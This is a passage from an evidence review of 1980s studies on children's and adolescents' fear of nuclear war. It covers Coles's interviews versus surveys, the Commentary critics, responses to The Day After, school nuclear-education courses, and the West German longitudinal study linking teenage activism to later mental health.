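| New York, 1962–63 | To imagine the world in ten years | 39% of the poorest (outside Harlem) and 100% of the richest mentioned war |
| Michigan, 1982 | Whether annihilation was probable | 46% of black and 34% of white seniors agreed |
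| Finland, 1983 | Three main fears, then questions about war | Teenagers of every class thought about war |
| Chicago, 1983–84 | Problems facing the world | No difference |
| Toronto, 1984 | How often they felt afraid | Those afraid almost daily were poorer than the rest |
| New Jersey, 1980s | Fear and expectation of war | Similar across economic backgrounds |

The Chicago result is weaker than it looks because the sample ran only from the lower to the upper middle class, so it included few children like those Coles met in Roxbury. The New Jersey survey, *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, is more useful because it covered 10,720 students. Only Escalona's New York figures support Coles. She gave the same explanation he did, that poor children have more immediate troubles, but her poorest children wrote less about everything, not only nuclear war.

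The Toronto answers come closest to a direct test of Coles's claim that nuclear fear was found mainly among well-off children, because they record how often pupils felt afraid. They count against the claim, since the pupils who felt afraid almost every day were not richer than their classmates.

The evidence supports Coles's claim about activist parents somewhat better. In California and Toronto, pupils who had talked about nuclear war at home more often also worried about it more. But only a minority had talked about it often. In the California survey, 58 percent were worried or very worried, while 90 percent had discussed the subject with their parents a few times at most. Even if every pupil who had discussed it more often was worried, at least 48 percent of the whole sample worried despite rarely or never having discussed it with their parents. Some will have overheard talk about it,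 but most of these families can't have been immersing their children in the peace movement.

### Whether long interviews and surveys measure the same thing

A survey records one answer to a question the researcher chose, while a series of interviews can show how often a subject comes up and what other concerns displace it. The two can give different results without either being wrong, just as far more California pupils said they were worried about nuclear war when it appeared on a list than had named it unprompted. A child who never mentioned the bomb in 25 conversations might well tick "very worried" on a form. Coles's method was better for finding out how much of a child's attention the bomb took up, but much worse for finding out what proportion of poor or rich children feared it, and his claim about class depended on those proportions.

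Getting to know a child well doesn't make the interviewer neutral, either, as Coles himself had discovered. According to Cultural Survival, Martin Luther King once spoke to him about the "luxury" white people had of turning their backs on politics. Coles then wondered whether his own lack of interest in children's politics was itself a political attitude, and went back to his old tapes to check. Having passed over politics in the 1960s, he could have passed over the bomb in the 1980s. The children may also have adjusted to him. A boy in Roxbury might talk to a visiting Harvard psychiatrist about drugs because he assumes the man came to hear about them.

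Beardslee accepted the main lesson of Coles's work, that researchers had to understand a child's worry in the context of the rest of the child's life. He proposed using both interviews and questionnaires with the same young people over several years. That would have shown whether the children who ticked "very worried" were the ones who kept bringing the subject up.

### Calling the unafraid numb

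Coles also disliked how campaigners explained other people's lack of fear. Helen Caldicott, a physician and one of the best-known disarmament advocates, attributed it to denial or psychic numbing. In a passage that The Harvard Crimson quoted, Coles objected that this meant accusing people of resorting to "primitive psychological defense mechanisms", as if intelligent people could not have other things on their minds. The Crimson's writer called the tactic bullying.

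The researchers commonly accused adults of avoiding the subject of nuclear war. Richter wrote with contempt of people who want the media to soothe them and who resent anyone who brings "repressed truths into broad daylight". Beardslee, usually more careful, also wrote that most adults had dealt with the subject "by denial and avoidance".

The Finnish follow-up study is a rough test of the idea. If calm teenagers had been suppressing terror, we would expect it to have harmed them in some way. But five years later, the students who had never feared nuclear war had the lowest rate of probable mental disorder. Someone who believes in numbing could reply that the harm was political, and point to the unafraid pupils in Toronto, who felt the most helpless. However, feeling helpless is itself a reason not to dwell on a danger.

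When Coles suspected that some frightened children were pretending, he discounted what they said about themselves, just as Caldicott discounted what calm people said. Neither had an independent way to tell who was sincere.

### "Terrorizing Children"

In 1985 Commentary, by then a leading American conservative magazine, published "Terrorizing Children" by the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn. They relied heavily on Coles to argue that psychiatrists had greatly exaggerated how many children were afraid. According to The Appendix, they also accused psychiatrists, including Lifton, of making children "hostages to ideology" by bringing them to testify before Congress. Soon after the article appeared, Finn became head of educational improvement at the Department of Education, as Phyllis Schlafly's *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism* mentions.

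According to a later article in Commentary, Adelson and Finn showed that most of the studies were the work of "amateurs in the field of survey work", and that the rest combined shoddy methods with an open political purpose. The charge of amateurism was fair for many of the studies, such as the surveys run by a high school senior in Massachusetts and a city physician in Akron, Ohio.

The charge that psychiatrists had invented the fear doesn't fit the Michigan surveys. Bachman's team were survey professionals who had written their questions before the freeze movement existed, and they found that nearly a third of boys in their senior year of high school worried often about nuclear war in 1982.

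The same Commentary article makes a better argument about the burden of proof. Because adults easily pass fear on to children, it says, psychiatrists who claim that children are terrified need very good evidence before they act on that claim. Otherwise the fears may be iatrogenic, meaning caused by the treatment itself. None of the surveys could rule this out, because none compared pupils' fear before and after they filled in the form or took the lessons that sometimes followed.

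Adelson and Finn also thought that children's fear, however common, had no place in an argument about defence policy. They were answering writers such as the ethicist Roger Shinn, who had suggested in 1984 that children's chance remarks showed an awareness of danger that the public seemed to lack. Adelson and Finn called the belief that innocence finds the truth more easily than intelligence "a notion too sentimental to withstand scrutiny".

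The critics were largely right that children's fear doesn't show whether a missile makes war more or less likely. Children may be frightened by a policy that protects them and feel safe under a reckless one. But if a policy makes children ill, a government should weigh that harm against the policy's benefits, as it would with lead in petrol. That argument needs evidence of how many children suffer and how badly, and researchers at the time had very little.

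Escalona (1964), who wanted professionals to work against nuclear war, had made this point before conservatives did. She called it trivial to dwell on the psychology of the threat if the weapons might really be used, and compared those who did so to people in a burning house who spend their time "reassuring the children instead of putting out the fire". For her the reason to act was the danger of war itself. Twenty years later some psychiatrists had made the children's distress part of the case for disarmament, so their case depended partly on how sound the surveys were.

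### The children who testified

The best-known hearing at which children testified was held by the House Select Committee on Children, Youth, and Families in September 1983. Besides Jessica Fiedler and Ursell Austin, the committee heard Gerald Orjuela, a twelve-year-old from Brooklyn. According to Mirga, Orjuela told the members he assumed they were sensible people, and that President Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov were intelligent too. He then asked why people used their intelligence for war and not for peace.

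Adelson and Finn had this kind of testimony in mind. No congressman could decently cross-examine a twelve-year-old on deterrence, which made the boy's question sound more powerful. The committee's Republicans had objected beforehand that defence policy was not a suitable subject for the committee "even if the witnesses are children". Thomas Bliley, who spoke for them, said the majority was ignoring the minority's views.

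The committee heard a dissenting expert, the Tufts researcher who mocked colleagues for passing over children's other worries, but most of the evidence came from the other side. Mack testified that about half of the high school students in the task force's study said nuclear developments had affected their thoughts about marriage and their plans, and that a majority said their daily thinking and feeling were affected. He was quoting answers to a questionnaire that presupposed such effects.

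Bliley blamed teaching materials for children's fears, but Austin told the committee that she had first heard of nuclear bombs at home, from a television programme about Hiroshima. She was only one witness, and whoever invited her knew roughly what she would say. But teenagers surveyed in several countries also said they had learned about nuclear war mainly from television.

### Blaming the freeze movement

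While some conservatives thought the fear was exaggerated, a columnist in Crisis Magazine accepted the surveys in 1984 and blamed the freeze movement for what they showed. The columnist cited a Washington Post poll from that February, in which 64 percent of respondents aged 13 to 17 named the nuclear build-up as their top concern, compared with 43 percent of adults. Twenty-four percent of the teenagers had dreamed about nuclear war, twice the share of adults. The columnist argued that Reagan's policies differed little from President Carter's, yet children had had far fewer nightmares in 1980, and blamed the change on activists and film-makers who had begun to use fear to win support.

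The claim that surveys exaggerated children's fear is hard to reconcile with Adelson and Finn's case, because if activists had terrified millions of children, the surveys did not overstate it. Coles's findings allow a narrower charge, that activists frightened mainly their own children, but this can't account for 64 percent of teenagers in a newspaper poll.

The timing doesn't fit the column well. Beardslee describes a steady rise in seniors' worry from 1976, and Randall Forsberg did not write the call for a freeze until 1980. The movement may have added to the fear after that, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the American missiles bound for Europe may have too, and these also worried adults. The columnist also wrote that Soviet children feared nuclear war less intensely than American children. Chivian's team found the reverse at the two Soviet summer camps it studied.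 There was no freeze movement there, although the state had its own peace campaign.

Educators for Social Responsibility, the teachers' group that critics accused most often, denied that it frightened anyone. Its head, Tony Wagner, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that "the last thing anyone wants to do is instill fear where there is none". He cited a study by the national association of secondary school principals, in which half of high school students were "deeply concerned" about nuclear war. That is a reasonable defence of talking to high school students, but it is little evidence about ten-year-olds, whom researchers had hardly surveyed.

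### Researchers with a cause

The critics were right about the researchers' politics. Mack, Chivian and Sommers all campaigned against nuclear weapons. Many psychologists shared their opposition to the arms race, and Kause and colleagues report that in 1982 members of the American Psychological Association widely supported a resolution for an immediate halt to it.

A researcher's politics need not spoil a result that other people can reproduce. Many studies seemed to reproduce this result, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several appeared in a single book published by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. According to the notes to Beardslee's review, the book included the Finnish, Swedish and Toronto surveys, one report of the California survey, and a New Zealand study in which half of 876 secondary school pupils expected the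 situation to get worse through more weapons or a world war. The book's editors wanted to show that the threat affected the young, and they would have been less likely to include a survey that found teenagers cheerful and indifferent.

The Michigan team and Gallup, who were outside the movement, also found that a large minority of American teenagers worried about nuclear war or expected it, so the politics of the researchers in the movement do not discredit that finding. Outsiders did not confirm that the worry was damaging children, and Mack's public statements about such damage went well beyond the evidence.

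Some of the researchers knew the danger. Beardslee thought investigators of nuclear fear had to watch themselves for something like countertransference, the feelings that a patient stirs up in a therapist. Proctor records that Hanna Segal called the relation between psychoanalysis and politics "very very tricky". The critics had political commitments too, since Finn went to work for the Reagan administration and Bliley was defending its policies.

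Beardslee concluded that it hardly mattered whether 30, 40 or 60 percent of young people were seriously concerned, because any of these was a very large number. Any of these figures is enough to justify teachers and parents in talking to young people about nuclear war, but none would have satisfied Coles, who wanted to know which children were afraid and what else was happening in their lives.

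## The Day After and nuclear education in schools

Critics who accused adults of frightening children had little proof, because nobody had measured children's fear before and after they saw something frightening. The American network ABC came close to providing a test on 20 November 1983, when it broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, to about 100 million viewers. Psychiatrists, teachers and campaigners had spent weeks predicting how the film would affect viewers, and several research teams then tried to measure its effects.

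### What people expected

The film follows a doctor in Kansas City and a farming family nearby as they go about their lives during a worsening crisis in Europe. Then the missiles fall, and many who survive the blast sicken from radiation. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to have a powerful effect. Freeze campaigners held viewing parties to win recruits, while the publisher of the conservative National Review predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear doctors' group, kept the next day free for distressed viewers.

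Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) report in *War of the Worlds Revisited* that the American Psychiatric Association, the American Academy of Child Psychiatry and the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of psychological harm. The federal emergency agency took on extra staff. Kenneth Porter, a New York psychiatrist, said that people who didn't talk about the film would "lock feelings of despair and fatalism inside them", an idea close to psychic numbing.

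Schools were just as worried. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, sent parents its first advisory about a television programme (Currence, 1983, *Educators Issue 'Parent Advisory' On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program*). Its president said that parents should "under no circumstances" let children watch alone. The other main union called the film sensational and would have preferred a documentary. Educators for Social Responsibility, the group that critics most often accused of frightening children, thought it unsuitable for anyone under 12 and wanted those aged 12 to 16 to watch with adults. A memo to New York City schools said that adults can tell a child that vampires don't exist, but that "the threat of nuclear war is real."

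ABC sent half a million copies of a viewers' guide to schools and community groups. The guide quoted Albert Camus, who had called the twentieth century "the century of fear", and asked viewers to discuss before the film how they felt when talking about nuclear war. Millions of people therefore heard, before they watched the film, that it would upset them.

### How much distress there was

The telephone lines that volunteers had set up for distressed viewers received few calls. "We anticipated a panic," one operator in the Washington area said. Some people were badly upset, including a ten-year-old girl who rang a Washington station, apparently while watching alone. But Overpeck found that news reports tended to open with distraught viewers even when they quoted as many calm ones.

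Thomas Boll surveyed health facilities for referrals connected with the film and found no effect. The Appendix quotes him as calling the warnings "gratuitous and over-exaggerated". His survey is good evidence that the film did not cause a wave of breakdowns, but a child who slept badly for a week would rarely be taken to a clinic. Referrals would also not have recorded a reaction like that of Alexander Zaitchik, who saw parts of the film from the top of the stairs when he was about to turn nine. Years later he remembered that he had spent his birthday party working out which way to run in an attack, and that the cake was tasteless.

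The best evidence about how the film affected children comes from a survey of parents. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner, 1986) reports telephone interviews with a random sample of parents of children aged 3 to 18, conducted the night after the broadcast. According to the parents, the film had not upset children much overall, and it upset older children more than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference because young children react mainly to what they see on the screen, while older ones react to what it means, and the worst thing about *The Day After* is the thought that it could happen. Schools had concentrated their warnings on the youngest viewers, who were the least affected. But parents can miss distress, especially in teenagers, and a survey on the following night could not detect fears that developed later.

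Daniel and colleagues measured anxiety directly, although in a small and unusual group. They gave questionnaires to 37 people aged 15 to 47, with a median age of 32, just before and after the film. Nineteen watched at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home, and about a third were active in groups that campaigned about nuclear war. The average rose from 40.9 to 54.7 on a standard scale of momentary anxiety that runs from 20 to 80, and scores for depression and hostility also rose. Nineteen of the 37 filled in the questionnaire again 72 hours later, and their average anxiety had returned to its level before the film.

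The rise in anxiety was large, but other upsetting films have produced similar ones. In an earlier experiment, students who watched a film of accidents in a woodworking shop became about as anxious. The return to normal is less certain, because nearly half of the viewers did not send back the last questionnaire and some of them may still have been upset. One man had left the study earlier, after writing "drained" on his form.

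### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Dorothy Singer, a specialist in children's television at Yale, had warned the public about *The Day After*. When little harm appeared, she told *The New York Times* that "if we hadn't warned parents," there would have been "many more problems than we had". She knew that many parents had forbidden their children to watch it or had watched it with them.

Part of this is probably true, since the warnings did change what some families did. Parents surveyed by Cantor and colleagues said that the mass media had influenced their decisions about whether to let a child watch, and that schools had done so to a lesser degree. Schools' advice mattered more to parents who had kept a child from watching.

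It is much harder to show that children would have come to harm without the warnings. Boll and Singer both expected few referrals after the warnings, so the low number does not favor either one. To decide between their views, a researcher would need similar families who had heard no warnings, but the whole country had heard them before the film aired nationwide on one evening. Comparing children who watched with children who stayed away would not help, because their families differed. Cantor's team found that parents who forbade the film were more likely to have been upset by it themselves, and their children may have been more easily frightened too.

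Daniel's team offered a version of Singer's explanation that does not depend on parents. In 1938, some listeners mistook a radio drama, *The War of the Worlds*, for news of a real invasion. Viewers in 1983 knew long beforehand that the film was fiction, and the advertisements reminded them. But weeks of warnings may have frightened people who never saw it.

### Opinions and the sense of efficacy

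Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found signs of such an effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt more passive about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less wish to survive, and had a weaker sense of efficacy. The researchers called these reactions "depressive". Many of the changes occurred across the whole sample, including people who had not watched, and the researchers concluded that the public controversy had contributed to them. Other news may also have contributed, since American missiles were arriving in Western Europe at the time.

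The same people were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film, even though they had become less confident that their own actions could help. Someone can feel obliged to act without expecting much from it, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that you intend to act.

National polls found that the film had hardly any effect on political opinion. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after, and found no change in people's views of defence or nuclear war. They also examined what the public sent to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Unexpectedly, the surveys showed a gain for President Reagan. His secretary of state,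 George Shultz, may have helped by appearing on ABC straight after the film to say that preventing such a war was already American policy.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Crossen's team asked mainly about policy and took its first measurement after weeks of publicity, so it could not have detected any effect the publicity had already had. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and asked about feelings and expectations. A film can leave people gloomier without changing their views on missiles. Two families appeared on public television, one supporting the nuclear freeze and the other deterrence, and each thought the film confirmed what they already believed. So did Reagan, who wrote later that it had left him "greatly depressed" and determined to keep a deterrent.

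Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, found that the measured effect of *The Day After* depended on the type of question, as the results of the surveys of children had. They interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but made no difference when interviewers asked them to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. Viewers also talked more about nuclear issues, but apparently because people who already talked about them had chosen to watch.

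In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that *The Day After* would weaken viewers' intention to work against nuclear war, because it aroused fear without showing a clear way to remove the danger. The study tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and questioned 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers, oddly, became more favourable to nuclear warfare. These changes in attitude do not show the fall in intention that Steyaert predicted, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that intention rose.

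| Study | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households, so probably mostly adults | Two weeks before, and again after | Weaker sense of efficacy, stronger intention to act |
| Crossen and colleagues | Random national telephone samples | Before and after, the same evening | Views of arms unchanged; gain for Reagan |
| Miller and Quarles | 92 and 232 adults in Knoxville | Before and after | Named nuclear issues more; ranked them no higher |
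| Steyaert | 63 undergraduates; 316 non-viewers | Before and after | Viewers more negative about the weapons |
| Daniel and colleagues | 37 people aged 15 to 47 | Before, after and 72 hours later | Sharp rise in anxiety, then a return to normal |
| Cantor and colleagues | Parents of children aged 3 to 18 | The next night | Little upset overall; more in older children |

None of these teams questioned a sample of schoolchildren directly. In *The Day After*, a preliminary report on the film's effects on children, Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) argued that reactions should be expected to differ with age. The evidence of teenagers' own views is mostly anecdotal. Six months after the film aired, The New York Times talked to students in New York and the Chicago area, and one said that the film would influence their vote that autumn. Matt Goldman, a twelve-year-old in Evanston, Illinois, called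 it "just a flop in our school".

One viewing of a frightening film therefore seems to have made many people miserable for an evening and a few for longer, while making hardly any ill. It did not turn viewers into activists. The evidence is strongest for adults who knew what to expect, and much weaker for young children who came across the film by accident.

### Knowing about the weapons

The psychologist Richard Zweigenhaft questioned high school students and college freshmen about nuclear issues in 1982 and again in 1984, a year after the film. In 1984 students were more likely to know certain facts about nuclear weapons, but they knew no more about the political context, and on some points they seemed to know less.

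Zweigenhaft's comparison can't show that the film was responsible. In those two years students had also heard about the freeze, nuclear winter and Star Wars, Reagan's proposed missile defence, and some had taken lessons on nuclear war. Zweigenhaft thought that students who knew how destructive the weapons were but not why governments kept them would respond to emotional appeals and accept "dreamy concepts" such as Star Wars. He suggested that this might help explain why the youngest voters had backed Reagan in 1984. But young people had many other reasons to vote for Reagan, including the economy, and a test of knowledge couldn't show which of them mattered.

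Commentary, from the other side of politics, similarly objected that a widely used teaching guide described the bombing of Hiroshima to thirteen-year-olds without explaining the war that led to it. Zweigenhaft feared that ignorance of politics would make students too trusting of Reagan, while Commentary feared it would make them too hostile to American defence. They could both have been right that students knew too little.

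### Nuclear war as a school subject

Schools were already teaching about nuclear war when the film appeared. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, counted some 2,000 schools that took part in a "Week of Education" on nuclear arms in early November 1983. Activities included letters to Soviet students, panel discussions on the history of the weapons and workshops on political action. The magazine Commentary later counted about fifty teaching guides and reported that New York, Milwaukee, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles had made the subject compulsory.

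Many pupils wanted such lessons. In Hargraves's survey in Burnaby, British Columbia, 75 percent felt they had learned little or nothing about nuclear issues at school, and 83 percent thought they should be learning "quite a bit" or "a lot".

Many of the 80 local chapters of Educators for Social Responsibility trained teachers to lead discussions of *The Day After*. The discussions began with questions such as "How did it make you feel?" and then moved on to arms and defence policy. Tony Wagner, the group's director, wanted pupils to learn something and not merely go through a "shattering emotional ordeal".

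The best-documented guide is *Choices*, which the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote for the National Education Association. The fullest description of it comes from a very hostile article in *Commentary*. The guide's ten lessons, for pupils of about thirteen, began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and accounts of Hiroshima, and pupils listed their feelings in small groups. Later they drew circles on a map of their own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide advised teachers to "admit your fears about nuclear war", so that pupils would admit theirs. In the ninth lesson pupils imagined a better world, and in the last they suggested action to take.

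Some of the content of *Choices* was poor. In one exercise, pupils received twenty tokens representing the "national budget" and then learned that nine of them, or 45 percent, went to defence. Commentary put the real share of federal spending at 26 to 29 percent. *Choices* also included a fable in which a hundredth monkey learns to wash its potatoes and the habit spreads to the rest of the tribe by a kind of telepathy.

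Both sides mostly guessed at whether the lessons frightened pupils. The clearest attempt to find out was Dawn Schell's master's thesis of 1986. Schell evaluated two pilot courses in British Columbia by giving questionnaires, before and after the courses, to students who took them and to control groups. The school course was meant to provide balanced information and to help pupils cope with it. Her samples were the 199 seventh-grade pupils in Burnaby described earlier and 52 university students.

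The seventh-graders who took the course became marginally more anxious, but their belief that they personally could help to prevent nuclear war rose significantly. Nothing changed significantly among the university students, though the sample of 52, including the controls, was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The younger pupils' results only partly answer the critics, because the course did not leave them feeling helpless but did add a little anxiety, as Commentary would have expected. A twelve-year-old has very little influence over the superpowers, so the rise in confidence may have made the pupils' beliefs less accurate. They may also have learned which answer the course favoured. Schell did not question them again months later, and her thesis thanks the staff of Project Peace, who had developed the course.

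### Courses that stopped at blast and radiation

Some campaigners had begun to doubt their own methods. For years Helen Caldicott and other physicians had given a speech, which insiders called the "bombing run", about what a single warhead would do to the city they were speaking in. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), the head of Physicians for Social Responsibility decided that the speech had outlived its usefulness when someone interrupted it to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?" In 1985 Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War warned that courses concentrating on blast, fire and radiation left many students "feeling more impotent and depressed than before the class began".

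Gottlieb reported an impression in a newsletter and gave no measurements. His impression fits the fall in people's sense of efficacy that Schofield and Pavelchak found after *The Day After*, which also showed the destruction without offering a remedy. But their respondents also became more willing to act, so the comparison does not establish whether such courses discouraged activism.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by McClenney and colleagues on messages about nuclear arms control. Participants received a message meant to frighten them, a message meant to strengthen their sense of efficacy, or information alone. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to take action than men in the other two groups, while women who received it were more likely to act. The researchers attributed the difference to the way men learn to respond to fear, which they called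 the "macho" response. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If the difference is real, a survey that combined men and women could find no average effect from a film because its effects on each sex cancelled out. In a separate study by the same team, watching a film about nuclear war had no significant effect on people's responses to the threat.

In an experiment from the early 1960s, which the Bulletin's article cites, researchers tried to persuade citizens to support community fallout shelters. Strong threats to their families' safety persuaded people more than threats to their own. Like the freeze campaign in 1982, and unlike *The Day After*, the experiment paired a frightening message with something specific to support.

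There is even less evidence on repeated exposure. The best available estimate for twelve-year-olds is the marginal rise in anxiety that Schell found, since a course returns to the subject over days or weeks. But that estimate comes from only one course, which also taught the students to cope. The Finnish study found a risk mainly among students who were afraid every week, but it did not record how often they had seen frightening material, so it can't show whether repetition had caused the fear.

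Researchers could have compared courses that gave students something to do with courses that did not. Two sets of classes could have studied the same facts about nuclear weapons, with only one set going on to write to Soviet students or to their own representatives, and both could have answered the same questions six months later. Thousands of schools were teaching the subject by 1983, so the classes would not have been hard to find.

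## Activism or fatalism: the West German study and the gap between belief and action

Gottlieb suspected that students who learned about nuclear war and had nothing to do about it ended up worse off. A team in West Berlin tried to find out whether he was right, which takes years. In 1985 the psychiatrist Horst Petri, the psychologist Klaus Boehnke and their colleagues collected questionnaires from 3,499 West Germans aged 9 to 18. They followed up with some of them every three and a half years for decades.

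### A sample found through friends

The researchers wanted to draw a representative sample from schools, but the Berlin authorities would not allow it. According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a later paper on the same people, the team appealed through local media and private contacts, and asked teachers, activists and others to hand out a four-page questionnaire. This is snowball sampling, which finds participants through chains of contacts that start with the researchers. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War supported the study, so many of those contacts, and many of the children's parents, probably belonged to the peace movement.

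The questionnaire asked about hopes and fears for the future. Richter, who chaired the physicians' West German branch, reported that political fears outranked private ones and that 53 percent of the girls and 47 percent of the boys expected Germany to be involved in a nuclear war within fifteen or twenty years. He wrote that the study had followed "strict scientific procedures" but did not mention how the forms had reached the children. The team's own report, *Zukunftshoffnungen und Ängste von Kindern und Jugendlichen unter der nuklearen Bedrohung* (1987), more modestly called it a pilot study.

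The ranking of fears is the shakier result, because children whose teachers campaigned against missiles would have heard a lot about them. The expectation of war is easier to believe. It is about as high as the 1983 British figure for a whole lifetime, but West Germany had the new American missiles and the border where a war between the alliances would probably have begun. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* found that only a quarter of New Jersey students expected a nuclear war involving the United States. None of these figures measures how worried the young people were.

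Petri's team also theorized that living under a constant nuclear threat harms children by shaping their ego, conscience and self-regard while these are still forming, which they called "nuclear deprivation syndrome". But a questionnaire that children fill in once can't show what shaped their consciences. Other psychologists in the German-speaking countries were already becoming dissatisfied with the method. *Entwicklungspsychologische Perspektiven in der Friedensforschung*, the revised text of a lecture given in Bern in September 1987, described questionnaires about children's fears of war as the field's "majority paradigm", reviewed Tizard's criticism of them, and found other research on war and peace more promising.

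### Worries about oneself and worries about the world

Boehnke later sorted worries by whom they concern. *Microworries* are about oneself and the people one loves, such as a failed exam or a parent's illness. *Macroworries* are about society or the world, such as war or pollution. The Michigan team had separated concern from despair, which depended partly on how likely the student thought annihilation was. Boehnke's distinction depends only on the object of the worry, not on its likelihood.

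Boehnke and others have linked poor mental health more closely to microworries than to macroworries. That would explain a 1990s result that Hajek and colleagues cite, in which students who feared war were more anxious by temperament but did not have worse mental health.

Nuclear war fits awkwardly into this scheme because it counts as a macroworry but would also kill the child's own family. A girl who lies awake worrying about the bomb may be thinking of them, and researchers will miss this if they class her answer as a worry about the world.

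### Twenty-one years later

Of the 3,499 young people, 1,492 left an address so that the team could contact them again, but most of these later dropped out. An analysis of the first six waves, which ran to 2002 or 2003, included 201 people, about 6 percent of the original number. A later analysis covering 1999 to 2017 included 242 people, some of whom had missed a wave.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes the participants who stayed in the study as highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, so they were not typical Germans. By their mid-forties, 61 percent had finished higher education and 13 percent had doctorates. In 1999, on a scale from 0 to 8, they rated helping others and protecting the environment at 6.2 on average, and success and power at 3.1.

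*Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) used the first seven waves, which ended in 2006. Half the original sample had expected a nuclear war within twenty years, and by then those years had passed. Boehnke and Wong used latent growth modelling, which estimates each person's starting level and rate of change. In 1985, when they were 14 on average, those who took part in the peace movement already had fewer microworries and more macroworries than those who did not. In their mid-thirties they still had relatively more macroworries.

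Teenagers who had thought the threat of nuclear war was high but had done nothing about it reported worse mental health 21 years later than activists of their age. The researchers had predicted that the harm would show up as more private worries. Boehnke and Wong concluded that failing to act against a danger one takes seriously is a long-term risk to mental health. They drew partly on theories of how people cope with stress. Boehnke also found support for an older psychoanalytic idea, that fear of a global danger turns into private anxiety if it has no outlet in political action. The results fit both explanations and don't favor either.

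The results also fit explanations in which activism had no effect. The activists had fewer private worries to begin with, so whatever protected them may have come before the demonstrations. Teenagers who expected a war but did not protest may have been shy, already unhappy or without friends to march with, and any of these could lead to a worried adulthood. The same may be true of the Midwestern adolescents Rudoy and colleagues studied, who were gloomier about their own futures the more threatened they felt. Growth modelling allows for different starting points but not for unmeasured causes.

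How the teenagers were recruited makes the problem worse. Many of the inactive ones were presumably sympathisers too, and someone who never joins in is more unusual among campaigners than in an ordinary school. The later samples were too small for the team to check whether the people who dropped out had fared differently.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether activism is good for people. Wake Forest Baptist's *Civic Engagement Can Help Teens Thrive Later in Life* (2018) reports a study in which teenage activists were more likely to have high education and income six years later, but also took more risks. Parissa Ballard, one of the researchers, could not say why, but suspected that activism frustrates young people, who are idealistic and "impatient with the slow pace of social change". Her explanation is nearly the opposite of what the West German result suggests.

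Truthout's *Making a Difference Makes You Happy* describes surveys of 344 American students and 718 adults, in which politically active people reported more well-being. But contented people may have more energy for politics. The German science news service idw reports that Matthias Lühr and Maria Pavlova's data did not confirm that civic engagement, from volunteer fire brigades to citizens' initiatives, makes people appreciably happier. Most of this research covers adults, and unlike Boehnke and Wong's study, none of it separates frightened people from the rest. There is therefore little comparable research to support Boehnke and Wong's result, which comes from a small and unusual group.

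The same panel provides better evidence on whether early fear led to later action. In the analysis of 201 people, being alarmed about the state of the world and knowing something about politics as a teenager predicted political involvement in the mid-thirties better than going to demonstrations did. All the information collected about their adolescence explained only about 12 percent of the differences in later involvement. Shani, Horn and Boehnke (2020), in *Developmental Trajectories of Political Engagement from Adolescence to Mid-Adulthood*, reviewed the panel after ten waves and concluded that giving young people opportunities for activism may have benefits, though probably only years later.

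### "Most people do nothing"

Nearly everyone who remained in the West German study had some sympathy with the peace movement. Fiske looked at the wider public in her review of more than fifty studies, mostly surveys of American adults. She summarised what the typical person did about nuclear war as "Most people do nothing." They did not write to their representatives, join or give money to an organisation, or sign a petition.

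When asked, people did express concern about nuclear war. Seventy-seven percent favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, and about 70 percent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from 40 percent in the 1950s. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of war at one in three. Fiske combined this estimate with the survival ratings and concluded that people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

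Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend of hers who had cancer and about the same odds. The friend seldom thought about the disease, believed she couldn't change the outcome, and carried on with her life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality. Fiske left open which of them was right.

People also imagined nuclear war in surprisingly little detail. Their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content, such as "utter destruction", as concrete content, and focused more on buildings than on people. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery. Antinuclear activists had more detailed images, of screaming people and miles of rubble.

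### How many young people were active

Figures for young people are scarce. According to Beardslee, very few of the students in the task force's study had taken an active position. Schreiner (1990), in *Neue Hoffnungen durch Gorbatschow?*, found that most West German adolescents thought that nothing could justify a nuclear war and that "better dead than red" was an outdated slogan, but only a few considered themselves supporters of a cause.

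The highest figure comes from a 1985 survey by Bosch and Adams at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, in which 15 of 60 students, or 25 percent, said they were engaged in some activity for peace. With so few students, the true share on that campus could have been from about one in six to more than one in three. The students also decided for themselves what counted as an activity. The share was probably much lower in an ordinary high school.

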